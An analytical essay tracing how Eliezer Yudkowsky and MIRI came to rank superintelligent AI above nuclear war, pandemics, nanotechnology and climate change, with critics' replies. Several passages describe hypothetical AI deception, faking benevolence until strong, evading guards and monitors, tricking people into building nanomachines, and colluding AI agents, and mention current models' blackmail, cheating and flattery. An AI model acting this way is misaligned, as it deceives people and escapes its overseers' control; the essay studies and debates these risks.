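# Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's view that AI dwarfs other existential risks

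## How did Yudkowsky come to rank AI above every other threat?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believe that AI smarter than humans threatens human survival far more than nuclear war, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology or climate change. They think the other dangers could kill a great many people but would probably leave survivors, while such an AI, built with today's methods, would very probably kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares therefore call for an immediate halt to its development.

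Yudkowsky is an American writer and self-taught AI theorist. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that took the name MIRI in 2013. Its president is now his co-author, Nate Soares. The institute was founded to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all important mental abilities, including science, strategy and persuasion. It then turned to how to make such a system safe, and later to warning against building one at all. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky also ran SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence and its consequences.

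The ranking depends on a distinction between two kinds of disaster. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but may leave survivors who recover. A nuclear war that killed four billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the other half of humanity rebuilt. In January 2014 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, discussed existential risk with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *conversation on existential risk* (2014), Muehlhauser says that the two sides' disagreement over which category to care about affected what they spent their time on. Yudkowsky had only just discovered that he should have been searching for "global catastrophic risk" to find Karnofsky's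 views.

### The race against nanotechnology

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky was a prominent voice on the Extropians mailing list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the list as the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism, the movement that hopes to remake human beings through technology. His ranking was then nearly the reverse of his later one, with molecular nanotechnology as the great threat and AI as the rescue from it. Molecular nanotechnology refers to hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. Runaway copying would produce "grey goo", a mass of replicators that consumes everything, and a war fought with such machines was called a "nanowar".

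Yudkowsky (1999) gave his reasoning on 5 January 1999 in *Re: Major Technologies*, part of an exchange with another list member, Billy Brown. He argued that nanotechnology was more destructive than nuclear weapons, that a country could develop it with less visible warning, that it favoured whoever struck first, and that there was more to gain from using it. Deterrence would therefore fail, he argued, and a nuclear power that felt threatened might launch its missiles early. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, had thought about prevention. Yudkowsky granted that defensive "active shields" might stop malfunctioning machines, but thought that military replicators would always beat them.

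Nuclear war on its own came lower in the order. It was Brown who wrote that "nukes won't end civilization". Brown's worst case was a huge death toll and a couple of decades at a pre-1940s industrial level, after which the march towards superintelligence would resume. Yudkowsky called this reassuring and then asked whether the survivors would do any better the second time. He guessed not. The means to build nanotechnology would come back quickly, he thought, while public fear of technology would fall hardest on harmless efforts to raise intelligence. So even in 1999 he judged a nuclear war largely by its effect on which technology came next. (He also asked everyone on the list, whatever their opinion of the matter, not to start one deliberately.)

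Yudkowsky wrote in the same exchange that humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI", meaning a quick win. The idea rested on the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965, in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and gains ability rapidly. He planned to oversee an open-source project to build such an AI.

By March Yudkowsky had estimated dates for both sides of the race. A critic quoted his estimates in order to attack them, in a message titled *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999). Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it", and probably less. His most realistic dates were before 2015 for nanowar and 2020 for a self-improving "seed AI" to pass beyond human level. His earliest dates were 2003 for the war and 2006 for the AI, the latter for his own project, Elisson. He was in a hurry because the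 war came first in both pairs of dates.

Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had the dangers in the wrong order. He considered nanotechnology and conventional war fairly dumb tools in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a conflict with a "Power", the list's word for a superintelligence, would be "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". The phrase resembles Yudkowsky's later writing, but at the time he disagreed. Yudkowsky (1999) answered within hours that a Power might turn out to be kind and that goo never would. He concluded that the best course was to build AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of the odds that it would be hostile.

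In another message of the same day, Yudkowsky (1999) called humanity's treatment by the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip" and said this coinflip was worth about ten times all the other happy outcomes put together. He did not multiply his figures out, but they are consistent. If survival has a 30% chance and ten elevenths of that comes through AI, the AI route contributes about 27 percentage points. Since that route ends in a coinflip, the chance of AI arriving in time would have to be a little more than half.

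Yudkowsky's case for building AI first required only that humanity be more likely to survive a superintelligence than to survive nanotechnology without one. He put the chance of surviving nanotechnology that way near zero, so even a one-in-ten chance of surviving AI was enough. When a list member suggested that the odds with AI looked much worse than a coinflip, Yudkowsky (October 1999), in *The next 100 months*, said he did not know but would not go below 10% or above 60%. Three months later den Otter proposed assuming a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and Yudkowsky (2000) replied that this was good enough for him. His 1999 range implied that AI already carried a 40% to 90% risk to humanity, and he ranked nanotechnology as the greater threat only because its risk looked closer to 100%.

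Yudkowsky combined this comparison with a second premise to argue for speed. In the October message he wrote that if benevolent Powers were possible, it would be because nothing stood in their way, not because people had made a heroic effort. He also thought that neither technology could be held back forever, since both would keep getting easier until one person could manage it. If effort cannot improve the odds of a good AI and nobody can stop the alternatives, about all people can contribute is speed. Brown (1999), who quoted the coinflip line on the list the next day, was less gloomy and thought humanity had a very good chance even without an early AI, but also wanted faster progress because people were dying in the meantime.

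SIAI grew out of this programme. *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky's strategy document from the same period, set 2010 as the target for finishing the AI, with 2005 preferable. He described 2010 as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, but said progress might just as well be slower. In October 2000, the new institute's best guess on its website was that its AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. On the same page, the institute answered yes to whether an AI it designed would be friendly to humans, though Yudkowsky had settled for even odds nine months earlier.

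### The reversal

Yudkowsky has given several accounts of what went wrong in his early thinking, and they differ somewhat in what they cover. The shortest is a paragraph in his book chapter on errors of judgement, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He writes that when he first thought about dangerous technologies, he worried more about an engineered supervirus than about nanotechnology. He expected the largest benefits from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After he had worked through the problems in detail, he still expected much the same benefits, but his worries "had inverted". The technologies with the most to offer now seemed to carry the most difficult risks.

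Yudkowsky offers the episode as an example of the affect heuristic, the habit of letting a general good or bad feeling about something decide both how useful and how risky it seems. Someone who knows little about a technology and likes it will tend to think it safe. This diagnosis fits his early enthusiasm well but gives less support to his final ranking. He says that "in retrospect" one would expect more powerful technologies to bring harder risks. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't show how much worse AI is than a virus. For that he needed the separate argument he made about AI in another chapter of the same volume.

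Yudkowsky's September 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia* describes more fully the stage in between, when he ranked nanotechnology as the greatest threat. He had grown up on books that treated fear of technology as ignorance. In 1997 or 1998 he joined a debate on whether attack with nanotechnology would be easier than defence. Fellow enthusiasts claimed that defence would be simple, and some talked of impenetrable diamond walls. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attack had had the advantage over defence since 1945. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at stake.

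*Raised in Technophilia* describes how Yudkowsky responded to the discovery. He decided that the world had to go "full steam ahead on AI" to get there before nanotechnology. He had been planning to do this anyway, "but now, with a different reason", and he did not revisit the conclusions he had reached while he thought the future was safe. His own account gives critics strong grounds to accuse him of rationalisation. It also raises the question of whether he rationalised his later view, because AI stayed at the centre of his thinking throughout, first as the great benefit, then as the rescue and finally as the threat.

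Unlike the first, Yudkowsky's second change of mind, which he dates to late 2002, also changed his plan. By then he had admitted that someone would have to make an AI friendly, but he did not really believe that the attempt could fail. As he came to better understand optimisation, the process of searching a huge space of possibilities for the few that meet a goal, he looked again at his 1997 AI proposals. He decided that, to the extent they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. He reasoned that good outcomes were a small target in a large space, and that even the most careful project in the field would be unsafe if it missed that target. He concluded that he had to stop and say openly that he did not know how to build such a system safely. This lowered his standing in a field that respected people who were ready to write code.

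His SL4 posts from the time record the new position. In December 2004 a list member, Justin Corwin, tried to estimate conservatively what AI would be worth to investors. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the estimate ignored both self-improvement and the survival of the species. He described AI as a technology "easily capable of wiping out the world". He now saw the task as building a Friendly AI, his term for one whose goals reliably preserve what humans value, before someone else threw together a self-improving program that took off without such goals. He wrote that the careless version was hard to build but easier than the friendly one, because the builders of a friendly AI could use only methods they understood. In 1999 he had seen a race between AI and nanotechnology, but he now saw one between these two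 kinds of AI, in which speed helped only if the friendly kind came first.

In the same post Yudkowsky confessed to an earlier mistake about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, and traced it partly to years of arguing with relatives who told him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. His confession is harsher on his younger self than his surviving messages from 1999 warrant, since they treat the outcome as a coinflip. He was wrong in those messages to believe that nobody could do much to influence the outcome. Once he thought that the outcome depended on the builders' work, and that almost all ways of doing that work ended in death, he no longer had grounds for the 50% estimate or for haste.

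A month later, in January 2005, he wrote that everyone would die if Novamente, researcher Ben Goertzel's AI project, succeeded. Goertzel accepted that advanced AI might be an existential risk, but he rejected the much stronger claim that a project like his would almost surely end in disaster. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he complained that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics without finding a clear logical argument for that claim.

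### The forecast that failed

Nanowar did not break out before 2015, and SIAI did not build a transhuman AI by 2010 or by 2020. Critics have held these failed forecasts against Yudkowsky's later warnings. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) groups him with Malthus and the Y2K scare, saying that he once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This slightly misstates the 1999 essay it quotes, in which 2010 is Yudkowsky's guess for when nanotechnology would arrive. But he did consider its deliberate misuse virtually certain and expected nanowar before 2015, so his forecast was still wrong. The reviewer concedes that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

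Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, makes the objection more carefully in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022). He finds Yudkowsky's earlier belief about nanotechnology closely analogous to his current one about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky had thought hard about an emerging technology, belonged to the community that discussed it, and was far more confident than other people that it would soon bring doom. Garfinkel admits that he picked unflattering examples and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He concludes that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has spent a long time on the question.

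Yudkowsky replies that he disowned his early work long ago. On his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In a later dialogue he quotes the 2015 and 2020 dates against himself, but pleads that he was nineteen and that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on such things. Defenders add that a forecaster who sees his errors and changes his methods deserves some credit. That is fair, though the bad predictions remain part of his record. Garfinkel also notes that the published regrets mostly concern why Yudkowsky took so long to fear AI, rather than these predictions. *Raised in Technophilia* supports this, since in it Yudkowsky regrets rushing towards AI but still counts discovering the danger of nanotechnology as something he got right.

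The technology did not arrive, so the claim that self-copying weapons would have led to war is untested and may even be true. The failed forecast does count against Yudkowsky's dating of inventions and his readiness to go from a plausible mechanism to near certainty. The second fault matters more here, because his ranking of AI also rests on a mechanism that nobody has seen play out in full.

Yudkowsky's practical advice is a further reason for caution. In 1999 he argued that nanotechnology looked almost sure to kill everyone and that there would be no second chance, and he drew an extreme conclusion, that AI should be built as quickly as possible. He later made the same kind of argument about AI and recommended the opposite. Anyone who had trusted his numbers in 1999 would have worked to build the technology he now considers deadliest. This doesn't bear on whether his account of AI is correct,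 since his reasons for fearing AI are different from the ones he gave for fearing nanotechnology. But it does mean that the ranking has to be judged on his reasons for fearing AI, and that his confidence in it adds little support.

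## Why would AI be worse than nuclear war, pandemics, nanotechnology or climate change?

Yudkowsky made his main early case for fearing AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006. It was published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Most of the chapter is about AI alone, so readers have to infer much of the comparison with other dangers. The argument is roughly as follows.

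1. Intelligence is the source of human power. Yudkowsky thinks people underrate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them picture Einstein next to an ordinary person, when they should picture a human next to a mouse. Guns and money look stronger than brains only to someone who forgets that brains invented both. Humans began with no great advantage in claws, teeth or armour, and came to dominate animals that had one. An AI that exceeded humans by a similar margin might also find sources of power that nobody was guarding.

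2. Possible minds vary enormously, so nobody can assume good will. Humans resemble one another for a biological reason. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each of them, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, so complex machinery has to be nearly universal in a species before it is any use. AI designs are under no such constraint, and Yudkowsky writes that two of them might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. He does not infer that an AI would attack. To go from "could wipe out humanity" to "would" is a fallacy, he says, like expecting a superintelligence to bake cheesecakes the size of cities because it could. His claim is that builders must deliberately find a design that preserves what humans value, and that they may wrongly believe they have done so. A program trained to make people smile might work well until it was powerful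 enough to fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

3. Self-improvement may bring sharp jumps in ability. Yudkowsky's analogy is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number was *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission set off. Below 1, the reaction died away. At 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes, because a generation of neutrons took about a tenth of a second and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly 2. The physicists had piled up the material slowly, layer by layer, but the change in behaviour was abrupt. An AI would run away in a similar manner if each improvement led, on average, to slightly more than one further improvement.

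4. A fast mind could gain the means to act on a large scale. Physics permits a brain a million times faster than a human one, for which a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. Yudkowsky imagines such a mind working out how proteins fold, emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and paying or tricking someone into mixing the vials. The proteins form a crude machine that builds better machines, and within about a week the AI has molecular nanotechnology. He offers this as an illustration, and warns that every added detail makes a story less probable. The general claim is that a mind with ages to think would find some quick way of acting on the physical world.

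5. The first such mind may settle the outcome. Yudkowsky calls this a first-mover effect. It requires that the first AI past some threshold could wipe out humanity if it were unfriendly, and could stop a hostile AI from arising or doing harm if it were friendly. A lead of a few hours might be enough. The first builders to cross the threshold would therefore have to succeed with Friendly AI at the first attempt, and do so ahead of any less careful rival.

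The argument depends most on sharp jumps in intelligence and a quick route to physical power. Yudkowsky grants that without them, a hostile AI might be little more of a threat than a hostile human genius. He admits that he cannot calculate how likely a jump is, though he thinks it more likely than not. He gives three reasons for assuming large jumps: he finds them probable, the assumption is cautious, and it discourages people from building AI they don't understand. The last two are good reasons for an engineer to plan for a jump, but not evidence that one will happen.

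### What bombs, viruses and a warming climate lack

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a virus or a warming climate, a capable AI whose goals conflicted with human survival would plan, and if people blocked one path it would try another. Viruses adapt, but by mutation, without foresight. The people who launch nuclear weapons can plan around defences, but they are human and mostly want to live. Yudkowsky puts so little trust in guards, monitoring or the threat of force because such an AI would look for ways around them. He thinks the one indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone.

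Planning also makes it less likely that anyone survives. Bombs and germs kill unevenly, and people become harder to reach as the population thins. Yudkowsky notes "a large gap between almost extinct, and extinct". Most disasters would kill the last survivors only by bad luck, whereas an AI that was converting the planet's matter to some other use would kill them in the course of that work. In the chapter's best-known line, Yudkowsky writes that such an AI would neither hate nor love people, who are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

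AI is not the only risk that allows no second try. Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error is useless against any existential disaster, whether from a virus or an AI, because there is no opportunity to learn from the mistake. But people have learned from smaller wars and epidemics. Yudkowsky expects people to learn much less from small AI failures, because a system can behave well while its programmers are smarter than it is and fail once they no longer are. The comparison between AI and other risks therefore depends largely on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones.

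Yudkowsky also argued that nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can control, whereas the raw materials for AI were already in every phone and dishwasher and only the knowledge to build it was missing. This argument is weaker now, because companies train the strongest systems in very large data centres, which are much easier to find than household devices.

### Why Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI first

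"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" calls AI a positive factor because a Friendly AI could help with every other danger. Overcoming another danger first would not give the same help with AI. If people survive nanotechnology, they still have to face AI, and the problem may have become harder. Nanotechnology would make enormous computing power cheap, which would let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it, and would do nothing to make it friendly. Yudkowsky imagines a benign international consortium that averts all the direct dangers of nanotechnology, after which someone uses the new computers to build an unfriendly AI.

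To illustrate the ordering argument, suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving AI and an even chance of surviving nanotechnology unaided. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive each risk separately, which gives it a 25% chance. If AI comes first and is friendly, it can deal with nanotechnology, so the chance of surviving both stays close to 50%. Rushing to build AI first would cancel this gain if it halved the chance of a friendly outcome.

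The argument also doesn't show that AI is the more dangerous of the two, since the chances in the example are equal. In 2002 Bostrom also favored developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but he ranked their dangers differently. He wrote that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other risks. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making it easier to copy human minds into computers, which some people might think a better route to superintelligence. Yet in his rough order of what might cause sudden extinction, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He meant the list as a basis for discussion, and he counted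 flawed superintelligence again under futures that humanity survives but largely wastes, so fourth place probably understates his concern. Still, ranking AI as the greatest risk requires the claims about planning, jumps and first movers.

Yudkowsky had another reason for not simply leaving AI alone: he thought the world was unsafe without it. He compares humanity to a person who does not age but can still die in an accident. To live for a million years, that person would have to reduce the yearly risk of death to almost nothing. The chapter gives no figures for this, but if the risk of extinction is *p* each year, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 0.1% leaves about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

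Yudkowsky doubted that human institutions could ever be that careful, and looked to better-than-human minds to reduce the risk permanently. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but people might make the world safer by ordinary means. It also adds up all the dangers without ranking them. At the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky describes smarter-than-human intelligence as the way out of this dangerous period and "also probably the single most dangerous risk we face". He calls AI "one road into that challenge", and it was the one he expected humanity to take. Another would be to enhance human brains. In 2008, then, he considered superhuman intelligence of any kind, rather than AI alone, to be probably the greatest risk.

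### The rivals one by one

The chapter says little about why the other dangers would fall short of extinction. Carl Shulman, a former visiting fellow at SIAI, gave some reasons in comments under Wei Dai's post *Against "AI risk"* (2012). Dai, a computer engineer and a regular on the discussion site LessWrong, asked why SIAI and its followers worried so much more about a sudden AI disaster than about war, biotechnology or nanotechnology. He thought this focus sometimes made them look like a doomsday cult. Shulman, speaking only for himself, answered that several items on Dai's list were forms of AI risk. He said he had researched the rest and found nothing else that was both as large and as neglected as AI risk.

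Shulman reported that experts on nuclear winter had told him that even a global nuclear war would be very unlikely to end the species. He also expected survivors to rebuild, because ruined cities would hold metals in a more accessible form than the original ores, and hydropower and biomass could partly replace fossil fuels. Another commenter doubted this, since earlier generations had used up the easy coal and oil. He asked for sources and pointed out that hydropower works only in certain places and that electricity grids take a lot of skill to run. Bostrom was also unsure, and thought that a society reduced to primitive conditions might never recover. Shulman's case that humanity would survive a nuclear war is stronger than his case that it would recover, and a permanent collapse would be an existential catastrophe even if millions of people lived through it.

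Another objection, from a commenter on the same post, was that if 99% of people died and the rest spent millennia as hunter-gatherers, this would hardly be better than extinction. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, nuclear war is much closer to AI in severity, whatever happens afterwards. The ranking is clearest for those who give great weight to the generations that would never be born.

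Shulman thought a biological disaster was much more likely to kill a great many people than to kill everyone. For AI he thought the two risks were close in size, since an AI able to kill billions could probably kill everyone. Bostrom had described a more worrying biological case, in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. Shulman answered that smaller outbreaks can warn governments to prepare for larger ones, and that biological threats already drew vastly more money than AI did. The difference in funding affects where an extra researcher or donor could do the most good, not which danger is greater, and attention to AI has grown a great deal since 2012.

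Yudkowsky ranked nanotechnology second and, according to Shulman, often named it as the risk he would turn to if he learned that AI was impossible. Shulman, who had read decades of work by the Foresight Institute and others, was less convinced of the danger. He thought that nanotechnology could cause extinction mainly by mass-producing weapons that killed the survivors of an all-out war, such as robots that hunted them down or replicators that destroyed the environment they needed to live. A nanotechnological war could therefore kill everyone, whereas ordinary bombs tend to leave survivors. This may be why Yudkowsky ranked nanotechnology so high, even though the machines still don't exist.

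Climate change comes up only in passing. It is missing from the hazards Yudkowsky lists at the end of his chapter, and Shulman mentions it only as one of the subjects he had looked into. In an interview with the mathematician John Baez, Yudkowsky argued against putting effort into environmentalism, and Baez later wrote that the conversation had helped turn him away from environmentalism in the customary sense. Bostrom comes closest to making an argument in this early literature. He placed runaway warming last on his list of sudden extinctions and hoped that technology would counteract it before it became truly dangerous. Readers can build a case from Yudkowsky's premises, since warming is slow, visible and does not resist countermeasures, but he left most of it unstated. Other contributors to the 2008 collection disagreed. In the chapter after Yudkowsky's, the physicist Frank Wilczek named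 nuclear weapons and climate change as the sources of the most urgent and realistic catastrophes. Much of the disagreement may arise because Wilczek was not asking which danger was most likely to kill everyone.

### From building Friendly AI to stopping

SIAI's strategy in 2010 was still based on the idea of AI as a remedy. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that the danger was "indifference, not malice". An AI might take all the available energy for its own goals, and might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to take it. But they thought a good AI could cure diseases and avert long-term nuclear risks. They expected these benefits and AI's competitive advantages to make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce, so they chose to promote Friendly AI instead. They also wrote that it was not their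 job to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly.

MIRI published *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. *The Problem* says that if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's knowledge and techniques, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It adds that without an aggressive near-term policy response, MIRI's research leaders would put the probability of extinction "upward of 90%".

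Much of the reasoning is familiar from 2008. MIRI still expects AI to go well past human ability, helped by an intelligence explosion, and still expects most possible goals to be fatal to humans. The builders still have to solve many problems "on the first critical try". One link in the old protein story has even come true, since MIRI counts the prediction of protein structures among the tasks at which AI quickly overtook the best human experts. (Building working machinery out of proteins is another matter.)

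MIRI has changed its account of why an AI's goals would be wrong. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a nightmare in which the field had powerful, mature techniques that could produce an unfriendly AI but not a friendly one. He named neural networks as an example of a technique too opaque for building a friendly AI. MIRI now thinks this is roughly what happened. Engineers "grow" modern systems by training them and cannot determine their goals by inspecting the result. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a taste for junk food. Training likewise tends to instil rough substitutes for the intended goal, which may diverge from it as the system becomes more capable.

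Nanotechnology is also no longer the main risk that MIRI compares with AI. At the start of *The Problem*, MIRI's researchers quote a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but not nanotechnology. And they no longer hope to build a Friendly AI soon. They believe that safe designs are possible in principle, but describe them as a long-term hope that isn't realistic for near-term systems.

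Without that hope, waiting gives humanity a better chance of survival. Suppose that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving if it built superintelligence now, and a 20% chance if it did so after another century of research. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through the century, so waiting would raise its overall chance from 10% to about 18%. This assumes that the delay is possible and that the research makes progress, but it shows how Yudkowsky could keep much of his 2008 argument and still move from wanting to build superintelligence to wanting to stop it.

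## How far can the ranking be trusted?

A ranking of extinction risks rests on human judgement, because nobody can check it against a record of past extinctions. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the companion to his 2008 chapter on AI, collects experiments on how badly people judge rare and enormous dangers. He used them mainly to explain why people neglect such dangers, but they apply equally to his own estimates.

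### Four ways to misjudge a catastrophe

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, which is called the availability heuristic. Managers of flood plains seem to prepare for losses no larger than those from the worst flood in recent memory. No one remembers a human extinction, so people may underestimate its probability. But films can also supply examples, and Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the Terminator series as if it were a documentary. Extinction by machines may therefore come to mind more easily than extinction by a virus. The choice of historical examples can have a similar effect. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares recall dangers that people played down, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl, and The Guardian's reviewer responded with a list of false alarms.

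Scope neglect is a failure to respond to the size of a problem. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people react to human deaths in the same way, a war that kills half of humanity and an AI that kills everyone will feel about equally bad, and people will overlook the difference on which the ranking depends. People who multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake can make the opposite mistake. If they count every generation that would never be born, the total is so large that even a badly founded probability seems enough to justify the ranking.

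The evidence on overconfidence is the most awkward for Yudkowsky. Subjects in one experiment gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer to a factual question. Out of 1,000 answers, 426 fell outside the range, when about 20 should have. In another study, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right were correct 73% of the time, and at 1,000 to 1 they were correct 81% of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert says "a million to one" without hard data or a well-tested model, the true figure is probably closer to 20 to 1. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls AI extinction practically impossible. It is also a reason to distrust Yudkowsky, who, according to Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, told the columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Those are odds of about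 200 to 1. (In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky disowns an old forecast of his own, a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, as "complete gibberish".)

The conjunction fallacy is the belief that a detailed story is more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. In the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then break off relations. Their estimate was higher than the one other forecasters gave for the break alone. Business students planning a trip to Bangkok would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for terrorism insurance on the whole trip.

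Yudkowsky adds that people overrate the chance that seven events of 90% probability will all happen, and underrate the chance that at least one of seven 10% events will. If the events are independent, the first chance is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and the second is about 52%. A vivid story like his own protein story is a case of the first kind, and so is a long list of precautions that all have to work. He treats extinction in the next century as a case of the second kind, since any one of many causes would be enough. This is a good argument for worrying about extinction, but not for ranking AI first among the causes.

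Yudkowsky thought that knowing about biases could be dangerous, because people look for them in their opponents. He cited experiments on attitudes to gun control and affirmative action, in which the best-informed subjects were the most prone to biased reasoning because they knew more facts to use against unwelcome arguments. He advised showing that opponents have their facts wrong before diagnosing their psychology. That rule applies to critics who attribute the fear of AI to films, and to MIRI if it attributes their criticism to an inability to imagine extinction.

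### A chain or a set of alternatives?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson doubted that a single AI project would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He argued that progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which rival groups copy or buy from one another, so a leader seldom gets far ahead. Earlier leaps in economic growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry, had not let one small team take over.

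Yudkowsky replied in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* that his argument did not depend on any one route to a jump, which might come from a new insight, spare computing power or an AI's work on its own design. He also called his view an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds bold but only denies a coincidence. AI could improve at a huge range of speeds, and it would be odd if the actual speed fell in the narrow band that human institutions can keep up with.

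His reply strengthens one step in the case for ranking AI first, but the other steps still have to hold. It also helps less than the number of routes suggests, because the routes all assume that better hardware or design would quickly lead to much greater power over the world. If that assumption is wrong, they could all fail.

The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly attack the other steps. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in Reason, calls the argument a "daisy chain of thought experiments". Kraus, writing for the law and security publication Lawfare, thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would actually defeat humanity, and what people will do before one exists. He suggests that earlier AI systems might help researchers solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that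 a system able to do this would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus also points to possible obstacles to a takeover, such as secure laboratories, cheap AI monitors and billions of other AI agents that might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with each other, since nobody would know how to keep them on humanity's side.

If each of Kraus's three questions had a 90% chance of going the way Yudkowsky expects, independently of the others, the chance of all three doing so would be about 73%. For the combined chance to reach 99.5%, each would need about 99.8%. The questions are probably not independent, since people who are careless about alignment may also be careless about security, and this would raise the combined figure. Even so, someone could agree with Yudkowsky on every question, with a little doubt about each, and end up much less confident than he is.

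In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review in Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that the case still depends on a sudden takeoff, because people can learn from AI's failures if it improves gradually. She thinks the book barely defends this assumption. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but that it has spent years in between. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an alignment researcher defends him by pointing out that the AI in the book's story can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. The researcher compares the situation to an asteroid that people have one chance to deflect. Earlier experience with spacecraft would help them, but it wouldn't give them a second attempt.

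The asteroid comparison counters the claim that gradual progress gives people several tries at the final test. But Yudkowsky's near-certainty is justified only if people would fail that test even after years of practice on weaker systems, and the comparison doesn't show that they would. Gradual progress therefore doesn't remove the danger, but it does make his confidence harder to justify.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that MIRI's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because its predictions concern only future superintelligences and can't be tested on earlier systems. All three have a stake in the matter, since critics accuse their company, Mechanize, of helping to destroy the world. When Yudkowsky and Soares list blackmail, cheating and flattery by current models as signs of alien drives, Barnett and colleagues reply that these are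 very human vices. They also observe that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, through ordinary testing and repair.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to that essay, the LessWrong commenter S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without humans, so none has anything to gain from trying to kill them. This is a fair explanation of why the good behaviour of weak systems proves little, but it partly concedes the complaint that predictions of doom can't be falsified, since the decisive test would come too late for anyone to use the result. The optimists have a similar problem, because they can't show in advance that fixes that worked on chatbots will work on a system that can resist them.

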